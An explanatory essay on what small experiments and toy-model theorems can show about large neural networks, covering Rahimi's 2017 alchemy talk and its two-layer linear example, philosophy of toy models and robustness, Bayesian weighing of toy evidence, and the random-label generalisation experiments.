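# What minimal experiments and toy-model theorems show about neural networks

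## What are minimal experiments and toy-model theorems, and why use them?

Neural networks are the computer models behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems. People build them largely by trial and error, and no general theory yet explains why the large ones work as well as they do. Many researchers therefore study networks small enough that they can control every part or solve the equations on paper, and then use the results to reason about large ones.

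### How a neural network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, the *weights*, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by moving all the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and then doing so again, often many thousands of times. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

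$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The step size η, or learning rate, is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that someone chooses before training begins. The width of the layers is another.

*Training error* is the network's error on the examples it learned from, and *test error* is its error on new examples of the same kind. A network *generalises* if it also does well on the new examples. The *transformer*, the design used in current language models, takes in a sequence of words or word fragments. At every layer, each position can use information from other positions.

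In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value during training, which is more than most sciences can hope for. They say neural networks are still hard to understand because architecture, data and learning rule interact in ways too complex to follow.

### The small cases

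A *minimal experiment* keeps only the ingredients needed to show an effect, then varies one of them. For example, Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, replaced the 784-pixel images of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, with artificial one-dimensional "digits" of 40 numbers each. A convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors along the whole input, classified 94% of unseen digits correctly. A plain network without that built-in structure classified 68% correctly. When Greydanus shuffled the 40 positions and changed nothing else, the convolutional network dropped to 56%, while the plain one stayed at 68%. On this data, the convolutional network does better because neighbouring points are related.

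A *toy model* is a system deliberately oversimplified so that its behaviour can be calculated or the whole of it inspected. Physicists have long worked this way, and Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention the proverbial cow that a physicist models as a sphere. The usual toy model for neural networks is linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In *A Toy Model*, a chapter of university lecture notes, Grosse suggests that when a neural network behaves oddly, the first question should be whether linear regression does the same.

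A *toy-model theorem* is a proved statement about a toy model, offered as a reason to believe something about real networks. The *target system* is the realistic network that researchers want to understand, and a result *transfers* if it also holds there. The proof establishes the result only for the toy model. Inferring that the result transfers is a separate step, which can fail even if the proof is correct.

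### The alchemy talk

Much of the present argument over such work goes back to a speech that Ali Rahimi, then at Google, gave in December 2017. He and Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the "test of time" award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference, for an older paper. In accepting it, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He did not want systems for healthcare and public debate to rest on that kind of knowledge. He called for simple experiments and simple theorems as building blocks for understanding larger phenomena.

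The speech had an example of its own. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them, so that it merely multiplies its input x by one matrix W₂ and then by another, W₁. (This is the smallest kind of *deep linear network*.) Ask it to reproduce Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. The accompanying notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, shows that for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution the loss reduces to a comparison of matrices:

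$$L(W_1,W_2)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_1W_2x-Ax\rVert^2=\lVert W_1W_2-A\rVert_F^2$$

The last expression is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W₁W₂ and those of A. Inputs have six coordinates and outputs have ten, which makes 96 weights in all. One perfect solution is for W₂ to be the identity matrix and W₁ to equal A.

Gradient descent had trouble finding any such answer. The notebook runs plain gradient descent and Adam, a variant that gives each weight its own step size, for 3,000 steps at each of four learning rates. The loss drops by a few orders of magnitude, then nearly stops falling while still well above zero. More data would not help, because minimising the exact expected loss produces similar curves.

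The talk's explanation involved the *condition number* κ of A, which is the most that A stretches space in any direction divided by the least. If κ is 1, a sphere stays a sphere, but if κ is 100,000, it becomes an ellipsoid whose longest axis is 100,000 times its shortest.

Grosse uses a simple calculation for a bowl-shaped loss to explain why a needle slows gradient descent, and the result is a typical example of a toy-model theorem. If the bowl has curvature c in some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in that direction by (1 − ηc). In the steepest direction, where the curvature is c_max, η has to stay below 2/c_max, or the steps overshoot by more and more and training diverges. But the same η applies in the flattest direction, where the curvature is c_min and each step removes hardly any of the error. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy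 therefore grows in proportion to c_max/c_min.

That ratio is the condition number of the loss's curvature, which need not be that of A. With a single layer, in fact, A would make no difference, since the bowl would be equally steep in every direction. The trouble comes from having two. Consider one direction in which A stretches by S, and give each layer a single weight there, a and b. Nam and colleagues write out how the two weights move under gradient descent with very small steps (leaving out a factor that equals 1 for these inputs):

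$$\frac{da}{dt}=-b\,(ab-S),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-a\,(ab-S)$$

The speed of each weight has the other weight as a factor. If the layers share the work equally, so that a = b = √S at the solution, the curvature there comes to 2S. Strongly stretched directions thus get steep walls and weakly stretched ones get a nearly flat floor, and the condition number of A has become the condition number of the training problem. At κ = 100,000, even the largest stable learning rate removes only about one part in 50,000 of the remaining error per step in the flattest direction. Three thousand steps would remove some 6% of it. (Mathematicians can solve this network's whole course of training exactly, given a suitable starting point.)

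### How well the example held up

The example drew criticism within days. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht report that a colleague found the condition number in the talk, 10²⁰, suspiciously high. They reran the experiment with a condition number of 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

The published code suggests that the change may have mattered less than it sounds. The code builds A by multiplying ten random rows by ten evenly spaced factors, from 1 to the nominal condition number. The largest nine factors lie within a ninefold range. Since A has only six columns, nine rows of comparable size will normally keep its smallest stretch from being tiny. The true condition number was therefore probably in the tens or hundreds at either setting, which would explain why the two looked alike. If so, A's shape accounts for less of the slowdown than the talk implied, and the choice of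 learning rates perhaps for more.

Later work fits this reading fairly well. In *L4*, Rolínek and Martius (2018) ran Recht's code with a nominal condition number of 10¹⁰ and confirmed that standard methods diverged or plateaued early at most learning rates, with tolerable rates found only by a fine search. But their own method, which follows ordinary gradients and recomputes the step size at every step from the current loss, brought the loss below 10⁻⁸ in about a second. So gradient methods can get below the "floor" that the notebook describes. The notebook's preferred alternative, the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, solves a small least-squares problem at each step. It needed only 68 steps, but when Rolínek and Martius doubled all the dimensions, it took about two minutes, compared with two seconds for their method. The problem has since become a standard test for new optimisers. In *Amortized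 Proximal Optimization* (2022), methods that use information about curvature again converge faster on it than those that use only the slope.

The two-layer example shows that gradient descent can do badly on a problem that has an obvious perfect solution and only 96 weights. It doesn't show that practical networks are as slow to train, and the addendum gives a good reason to doubt that they are. Rahimi and Recht write that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or one of its relatives can fit them. The networks in use are the ones that came through this process, whereas nobody had adjusted the two-layer example to make it easy.

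Another of the talk's examples turned out to be a software bug. Rahimi had described a network whose training collapsed after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and had presented it as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is. A colleague traced the collapse to one of Adam's settings, which the new rounding had turned from 0.999 into 1, an invalid value that leads to division by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded this in the addendum but stood by two other cases, in which merely changing the order of additions led gradient descent to very different solutions.

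In the addendum, they also explained what they had meant by "rigor", since many listeners had heard a call for more theorems. They wrote that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked, and they wanted experiments like those in physics, where researchers control the conditions in order to explain something. In a *Science* news article reposted by MindBlog (2018), Recht holds up physicists' toy problems as the model to follow.

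### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison with alchemy insulting and, worse, wrong. LeCun argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had once dropped neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because the networks came with no guarantees. LeCun compared sticking to methods because you can prove things about them to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

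Rahimi replied within hours and conceded part of the point. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was pedagogy rather than theory. Experts like LeCun had built their intuition by running more experiments than almost anyone else, but newcomers could not acquire it because the field talked about entire models rather than small building blocks. Simple experiments and theorems would let people pass on insights without confusion. LeCun agreed about the teaching but, according to Synced, replied that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, for the same reasons that the three-body problem has no analytical solution.

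The street-light image is a strong argument against choosing *methods* by what one can prove, but a much weaker one against choosing *objects of study* that way. The computer scientist Boaz Barak made this point in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018), arguing that somebody who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, does well to start where the light is and work outwards. LeCun's doubt about supply is harder to dismiss, and we can answer it only by looking at the theorems people have actually proved.

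Some people also rejected the diagnosis that deep learning is alchemy. Grosse objects that batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside networks that critics often cited as alchemy, came from principles its inventors understood well. Kolter (2024) gave a NeurIPS workshop keynote titled *Is this really science?* and subtitled a "lukewarm defense of alchemy". Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, still wrote in 2026 that training large models "remains more alchemy than science".

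### Why researchers reach for small cases

The most obvious reason to use small experiments is to save money. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, not the final training run, now make up most of the cost of developing a large model. A language model with four million weights trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, although Lourie and colleagues found that models of this size need a search over hundreds of hyperparameter settings, which reduces the saving. Small experiments are also fast. Greydanus compares small datasets to the fruit fly, from which geneticists learned a great deal about humans because it breeds in days, and reports finishing in two days a study of why some pared-down networks train well.

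Small cases are also easier to control. Researchers who generate their own data can change the amount of noise or shuffle the order of the points while keeping everything else fixed. They can't vary text from the internet this cleanly. Small networks are also easier to inspect, because a person can read every number inside a network that has only 96 of them. Researchers can record every number inside a large network, but there are too many to read through.

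Researchers can also sometimes prove results about toy models. Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can treat exactly and which shaped their intuition about atoms they can't. Even a network without nonlinear functions follows nonlinear equations during training, because its output depends on products of weights. But making a network solvable can remove important behavior. One popular simplification replaces a network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. The mathematics becomes that of ordinary regression, and researchers can often predict the test error accurately. However, such a network barely changes its internal representation of the data as it trains, so it doesn't capture the feature learning that Simon and colleagues count among the main strengths of real networks.

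## What kinds of claim can a result about a simple case support?

A single run is enough to show that something can happen in some network, but it takes far more evidence to show that it will happen, and by how much, in a network many thousands of times larger. The two-layer linear network from the alchemy talk is a useful example of claims between these two, because some of what people concluded from it held up and some didn't.

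### From "it can happen" to a number

The easiest claim to support is that an effect can occur. Gradient descent nearly stalled on the two-layer example, so it can stall on problems of that kind. A single run is enough to show this, as long as a software bug didn't cause the stall. Showing that the same thing can happen in large networks requires finding it in at least one.

The same run refutes any universal statement that covers it, such as "if a network has a perfect solution, gradient descent soon gets close to it". The result doesn't need to transfer to larger networks, because the statement covers small ones too. But people who believed the statement can still defend a narrower one, for instance about architectures that practitioners have already tuned. Refuting that would require a counterexample among the tuned architectures. The same limit applies to the tiny problems on which Adam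 provably fails to converge.

Claims about which ingredients produce an effect are harder to support, even if they concern only the small setting. To show that certain ingredients are sufficient, researchers build a system with those and as little else as possible, and check whether the effect appears. To show that one of them is necessary, they remove it and check whether the effect disappears. Greydanus did this by shuffling the positions in the artificial digits, which eliminated the convolutional network's lead. Rahimi and Recht tried something similar by rerunning the two-layer example with a lower nominal condition number, but this probably hardly changed the true condition number. The example still showed that gradient descent can stall, but the reason was now in doubt.

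Ingredient claims are established only for the setting in which they were tested. Judah Folkman, whose drugs had cured cancer in laboratory mice, reportedly told a journalist only that he could probably cure a mouse. Claims of necessity transfer especially badly, because a larger system usually has more ways of producing the same effect, and an ingredient that the toy model needs may have substitutes there. Claims of sufficiency can also fail to transfer if something in the larger system cancels the effect, as practitioners' tuning may cancel the effect of bad conditioning. To find out whether either kind of claim transfers, researchers have to add or remove the ingredient in the target system, or in something much closer to it.

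The next claim is that a mechanism found in the small case is a candidate explanation for the same effect in the target system. A mechanism qualifies if the target shows the effect and meets the conditions the mechanism requires. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is one such candidate. Showing that a candidate is the actual cause takes much more evidence. To show that poor conditioning slows the training of a large network, for example, researchers would have to measure the curvature of the network's loss in many directions and check that the remaining error lies mostly in the flat ones. They would then have to improve the conditioning, change nothing else, and see whether training sped up by about as much as the theory predicts.

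The hardest claim to support is that some quantity in the target system will take a particular value. Nobody would expect the 6% from the bowl calculation to turn up in a language model. The formula behind that figure may still be useful, but only with the measured curvature of the real loss, which changes as the weights move. To predict a number, researchers need measurements from systems that approach the target in size, an estimate of the error, and a reason to think the trend continues. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, distinguishes toy models from effective theories, which represent a system accurately at one particular scale. A toy model may reveal the minimal requirements for an effect, but predicting a number reliably usually takes something more like an effective theory.

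### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how something could come about from how it actually does. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call a toy model *embedded* if it belongs to a well-confirmed general theory and *autonomous* if it doesn't. One of their embedded models reduces the solar system to the Sun and a single planet. It gives the orbit as an ellipse, which is nearly right, and Newtonian mechanics lets physicists add the missing bodies back and calculate the difference they make. On most accounts, an explanation has to rest on assumptions that are at least approximately true, and here physicists can check that they are. Reutlinger and colleagues say that such a model gives *how-actually* understanding.

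Their standard example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. From a random start, the board soon separates into blocks, though the agents would have been content with a mixed one. The model again supports the two easiest claims, since it shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice and refutes the view that strong prejudice is necessary.

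Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives only *how-possibly* understanding of segregation in Chicago, meaning that it offers an account of how segregation could arise, without evidence that it did arise that way. They consider three ways to defend the model's false assumptions. The first is to put the missing factors back, but there is no general theory of how to do this. The second is to argue that the missing factors make no difference, but it is far from clear that income and education don't matter. The third is to take the model to describe what people would do if nothing interfered. But many things do interfere, and without laws for how the influences combine, nobody can work out how much of the tendency is left.

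They think such models still have some value. Besides settling what is possible, the models can lead to better ones. In one model of incomes, random pairs of people pool all their money and split it at random, and the resulting distribution has roughly the right shape. Its successor, in which people hold back part of their money as savings, fits better. But more realistic models can be harder to understand. A model of youth unemployment in Stockholm has 87,924 agents with states based on demographic data, and Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp how it works. People who study large neural networks also struggle to understand how they work.

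The philosopher James Nguyen replied in 2020 that Schelling's model does apply to real cities if we read it more modestly. Mild preferences make a city susceptible to segregation, and this is true of Chicago even if other forces override the susceptibility. Nguyen thinks it plausible that this amounts to a how-actually explanation, but it probably doesn't, because a city can be susceptible to segregation for one reason and segregated for another. Surveys find that many people want their own group to be the majority around them, and some sociologists blame discrimination in housing. If these factors explain Chicago's segregation, the city would be segregated even without the mild preferences in Schelling's model, and its susceptibility, though real, would not be the cause.

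A toy model may correctly show that bad conditioning makes networks prone to slow training, but a large network that trains slowly may do so because its gradients are noisy. To tell whether conditioning is the cause, we need to know whether the large network would train faster if its conditioning were better.

Even a how-possibly claim needs some support. Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, discusses the view that models are credible imaginary worlds from which we can reason to the real one. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, asks whether credibility shows that anything is possible. Such claims are easier to support with small networks than with checkerboard models. A checkerboard of agents only represents a city, whereas a network with 96 weights is a neural network, so whatever it does is something neural networks can do.

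### Is a toy neural network embedded or autonomous?

The argument for calling a toy model of a neural network embedded is that we know the rule by which large networks learn, because people wrote gradient descent into the training code. A researcher who has left out the nonlinear functions can put them back and run the network again. For some results, mathematics also shows how accurate the simplification is. Near a typical minimum, a smooth loss is approximately a quadratic bowl, and the approximation improves as the weights get closer to the minimum. The calculation of the largest stable learning rate is therefore nearly as well embedded as the model of the Sun with one planet, as long as training stays in such a region.

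The update rule depends on the data through the loss, and nobody has a well-confirmed theory of how images or sentences are distributed. Toy models often draw their inputs from a normal distribution, and no theory shows how to get from that distribution to English text or how large the error is. In this respect, a toy network is an autonomous model, just as Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation is.

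A closer match in physics is the MIT bag model, which treats a hadron, a particle such as the proton, as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. Physicists have the underlying theory, quantum chromodynamics, but at low energies they can solve it only with heavy computer simulations that are hard to understand. The bag model keeps one feature of the theory, the confinement of quarks. Physicists justify the model with a story that connects it to the theory, though it isn't a model of the theory in the strict sense. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding it gives.

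Toy networks are in much the same position. The rule is exact, but for most questions researchers can find out what follows from it only by training the large network, and they connect the toy to the target with an argument that falls short of a derivation. How much extra evidence a result needs depends on where it comes from. Researchers mainly need to measure a new network's curvature to apply the limit on the learning rate to it, but they need to rerun Greydanus's comparison of two architectures before applying it to data quite unlike the artificial digits.

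Toy networks are also unusual in that their target is another artificial system. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) examines a related case, the short rule lists and small decision trees that people use to make sense of an opaque model. People build each of these surrogates to approximate one particular model, so they can compare its outputs with the model's directly. Researchers don't fit a toy network to the large one, so they have to argue that the two are similar. But a toy network learns in the same way as its target, while a rule list may match a network's outputs well and still reveal nothing about how training produced them.

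### Why a caricature might work anyway

Some very crude models work well, and physicists can sometimes prove why. The lattice gas automaton, for example, models a fluid as particles that hop around a hexagonal grid by simple rules. Although real fluids look nothing like this, the model reproduces the parabolic velocity profile of smooth flow through a pipe when averaged over many cells.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a minimal model of a fluid explains the behavior of real fluids because there is an argument for why the differences between them don't matter, not because the model shares features with them. In this case the argument is mathematical. It starts with a large space of possible systems and repeatedly replaces each small block of a system with its average. The fine details drop out, and many different systems end up at the same fixed point,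 which makes them members of one *universality class*. The procedure shows which details are irrelevant to the flow and which features all the members share, namely locality, conservation and symmetry.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain the lattice gas, yet scientists never explain a simplified model by the real system. Lange adds that belonging to the class is itself a shared feature, so the account risks becoming an explanation by shared features, the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies to the first objection that the thing to explain is why such different systems all behave alike. On this view, the averaging procedure explains that, and nobody is using the lattice gas to explain water.

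On either view, a proof that the toy model and the target belong to the same class would justify applying the toy model's result to the target, so the disagreement matters little for questions of transfer. Neural network researchers have no comparably general procedure for sorting networks into classes, and they usually have to find out by trial and error which details matter.

### Assumptions that the proof needs

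Sometimes the details of a toy model matter because the proof depends on them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes this argument about economics in *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), and it applies to toy-model theorems with little change. She begins by defending unrealistic assumptions that remove disturbances. Galileo rolled balls down a plane as free of friction as he could make it because he wanted to see what gravity does by itself, so it is no objection that ordinary ramps are rougher. But economic models also contain false assumptions that don't remove any disturbance, and these can be thoroughly misleading.

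Cartwright (2002), in *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, discusses an example by the economist Christopher Pissarides, in which people lose skills while unemployed, so employers create fewer jobs and unemployment persists. Pissarides assumes two overlapping generations, each in the job market for exactly two periods, with every worker unemployed at the end of each period. He also assumes that a fixed function of the numbers of jobs and workers determines how many of them match, and that a particular bargaining formula sets wages. He needs these finely tuned assumptions to derive even the modest conclusion that a worker's chance of finding a job depends on the previous period's chance if workers lose skills, but not if they keep them.

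Economics has few basic principles, and Cartwright points out that economists can't draw interesting conclusions from their models without adding many assumptions about structure. A rigorous proof guarantees the conclusion wherever all the premises hold, but they may hold only in the model.

Theorems about networks have the same weakness. In the two-layer example, very small steps serve the same purpose as Galileo's smooth plane, because they remove the overshooting that large steps cause. But the nonlinear functions are left out for convenience. Without them the output is a plain product of matrices, and the equations for the two weights rely on this throughout. The inputs are also assumed to be normally distributed for convenience.

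One reply to Cartwright is to derive the result again from different assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, divide a model's assumptions into three groups: *substantial* assumptions, which describe the mechanism of interest; *Galilean* assumptions, which remove disturbances; and *tractability* assumptions, which make the mathematics possible. If a result survives when economists swap the tractability assumptions and keep the substantial ones, it is less likely to be an artefact of the mathematics. Economists also learn which parts of the model the result depends on. Similarly, the objection that "real networks aren't linear" stands until someone shows that the result also holds in nonlinear networks.

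Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis isn't empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense. A result that holds in twenty models may still describe a mechanism that plays no part in the target system. Cartwright complains that tractability assumptions most need robustness analysis but rarely get it. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, worries that replacing one of these assumptions may alter the mathematical structure of the whole model, so that economists are no longer comparing two versions of the same model.

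Neural network researchers can check whether a result depends on a simplifying assumption more easily than economists, who often have to replace one unrealistic assumption with another. Someone who has proved a theorem about linear networks can add nonlinear functions and train the network, even if nobody can solve the new equations. If the effect disappears, the theorem is still true, but only of linear networks.

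### How far should a result move belief?

A small result about a large network usually falls short of proof, so it helps to ask how much it should change one's mind. Let H be the claim about large networks and E the result in the toy. Bayes' rule gives the new odds on H:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that someone gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and that a toy result would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Seeing the result raises the odds from 1 to 1.5 and belief to only 60%. If the result would appear with probability 0.1 when the claim is false, the odds rise to 9 and belief to 90%. A toy model that behaves as the claim predicts is therefore strong evidence only if it would be unlikely to behave that way were the claim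 false.

The probability that a toy model will show an effect even if the theory is wrong is often high, because people design toy models to show the effect. A control can lower that probability. Many wrong theories predict that the effect will appear, but fewer predict that it will also vanish when one ingredient is removed.

A failure can be more informative than a success. If an effect has a 0.9 probability of appearing when a claim is true and a 0.6 probability when it is false, seeing the effect raises belief in the claim from 50% to 60%, while not seeing it lowers belief from 50% to 20%.

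Several weak results can together be strong evidence for a claim. Six results that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise belief from 50% to about 92%. But this works only if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the others. Kuorikoski and colleagues set the same condition for robustness. Six theorems that all rely on linearity don't meet this condition, and if linearity produces the effect, they count for little more than one.

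Selective reporting can greatly weaken the evidence from even a strong test. Suppose a researcher tries ten independent toy set-ups, each with a 0.9 probability of showing an effect if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and reports only one that worked. If the claim is false, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will show the effect. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim, and knows about the other nine attempts but not their results, should become about 61% confident, while a reader who doesn't know about them will become 90% confident.

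## What can be learned by changing one ingredient of training?

Researchers can test the effect of one ingredient of training more cleanly than doctors can test a drug. Drug trials need large groups of patients because no two patients are alike, but two networks can start from identical weights, receive the same data in the same order and differ only in that ingredient. (Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a single pair of runs can mislead.)

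Changing one ingredient of training can also test explanations. If two runs give different results, anything that was the same in both can't explain the difference by itself. And if people believe a technique works by reducing some harmful effect, researchers can keep the technique and put the effect back. If the technique still works, the explanation is probably wrong.

### Random labels

Many networks have more weights than training examples. Statisticians traditionally expected such models to memorise their training data and do badly on anything new, yet these networks often generalise well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put the usual explanations to the test. They trained networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and then trained them again after replacing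 every label with a random one. The images, architectures and training settings stayed the same. These are the accuracies with the usual safeguards against memorisation switched off:

| Network | Weights | Real labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
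| Plain, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

When Zhang and colleagues randomised all the CIFAR10 labels, the networks memorised them almost perfectly but classified new images no better than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Learning the random labels took at most a few times longer than learning the real ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels without any retuning. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random.

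Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network is enough to fit any labels. Take any n distinct points with d coordinates each, and any n target values. Some two-layer network with 2n + d weights outputs exactly the right value at every point. It computes

$$c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max(\langle a,z\rangle-b_j,\;0)$$

Here a is a direction in the input space, and ⟨a, z⟩ is the position of the point z along it. We choose a so that all n points have different positions, then put the threshold b₁ just below the first point, b₂ between the first and second, and so on. The first point activates only the first unit, so we can choose w₁ to give it the right output. The second point activates the first two units, so we can then choose w₂ to make their combined output right. Continuing this way fits all n points. The direction takes d numbers, and the thresholds and output weights take n each.

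For CIFAR10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest network in the table. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the evidence that gradient descent can find weights that fit random labels comes from the experiment.

### Which explanations survived

The experiment undermined explanations based on how flexible a class of functions is. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Another is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best function h in a class H can match random labels σ of +1 or −1:

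$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A value near 0 guarantees that test error will be close to training error, but networks that can fit random labels score near 1, which guarantees nothing. The score also doesn't depend on the actual labels, so it can't explain why Inception classifies 86% of new images correctly after training on real labels and 10% after training on random ones. *Uniform stability*, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case, doesn't depend on the labels either.

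Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that gradient descent can't be reaching only a small, simple subset of the functions that a network can represent, because the networks then couldn't have fitted the random labels. They add that the classical theorems are still true, since they guarantee good generalisation for simple classes of functions but don't rule it out for complex ones.

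The evidence about *regularisation*, meaning techniques that discourage memorisation, is less clear-cut. On CIFAR10, removing random image cropping and a penalty on large weights lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, removing all regularisation lowered accuracy from 78% to 60%. AlexNet with the weight penalty failed to fit random labels at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. That seems fair, since 60% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but regularisation matters much more in some settings than in others.

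Explanations that take account of the data, or of which solution training finds, remained possible. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied that networks can memorise noise without treating real data the same way. They trained a network from 100 different starting points, each time for one pass through the data. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that it had found patterns that fit some examples better than others. With random images, how often it got each example right varied only about as much as chance would produce. The researchers also found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise, and that well-tuned regularisation can hinder memorising noise without hurting generalisation on real data.

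A network trained on images with random labels still learns something about the images. The 2020 paper *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* found that this training can help the network later learn real labels for new images, although it sometimes hurts.

Zhang and colleagues suggested one way training might pick good solutions. A linear model with more weights than training examples can fit those examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights overall. But small weights aren't a reliable sign of accuracy. On MNIST, a preprocessing step raised the overall size of the weights from 220 to 390 and cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

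Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much simpler models behave in the same way. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, such as

$$\text{loss}=\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

The polynomial uses low-degree terms where they suffice, but it has enough high-degree terms to fit pure noise. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random CIFAR10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. These models show that deep networks are not the only models that behave this way. They offer only a possible explanation of why deep networks do, because the polynomial favors low-degree terms due to a penalty that Wilson added by hand, which the networks did not have.

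Wilson also points to a decades-old kind of bound that the experiment left standing. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a prior probability P(h), with higher probabilities for functions that have short descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error}(h)\le\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Unlike the measures of flexibility, this bound depends on the particular function that training found. A function that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, so the square root is at least 1.07. This makes the bound useless, because an error rate can't exceed 1. For real labels, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a model with millions of weights.

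Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only if the prior favours functions that fit the data, and no theorem shows that real images meet this condition. They think calling this preference "simplicity" makes an assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good method. The objection doesn't affect the bound itself, but it means we still need to explain why real data have compressible solutions and why training finds them.

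### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which Grosse defended against the charge of alchemy, dates from 2015. It takes the output y of each unit, subtracts the mean μ over the current batch of training examples, and divides by the standard deviation s:

$$\hat{y}=\gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{s}+\beta$$

The network learns γ and β. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who invented batch normalisation, said it sped up training by reducing *internal covariate shift*. As a network trains, updates to the early layers keep changing the inputs to later layers, and the technique was supposed to keep those inputs stable.

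Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that Ioffe and Szegedy had never made the idea precise or specified how to measure the change in the inputs, yet other researchers repeated the explanation as a well-known fact. The name added to the confusion, because "covariate shift" already meant a change in the inputs without a change in the relationship between inputs and labels.

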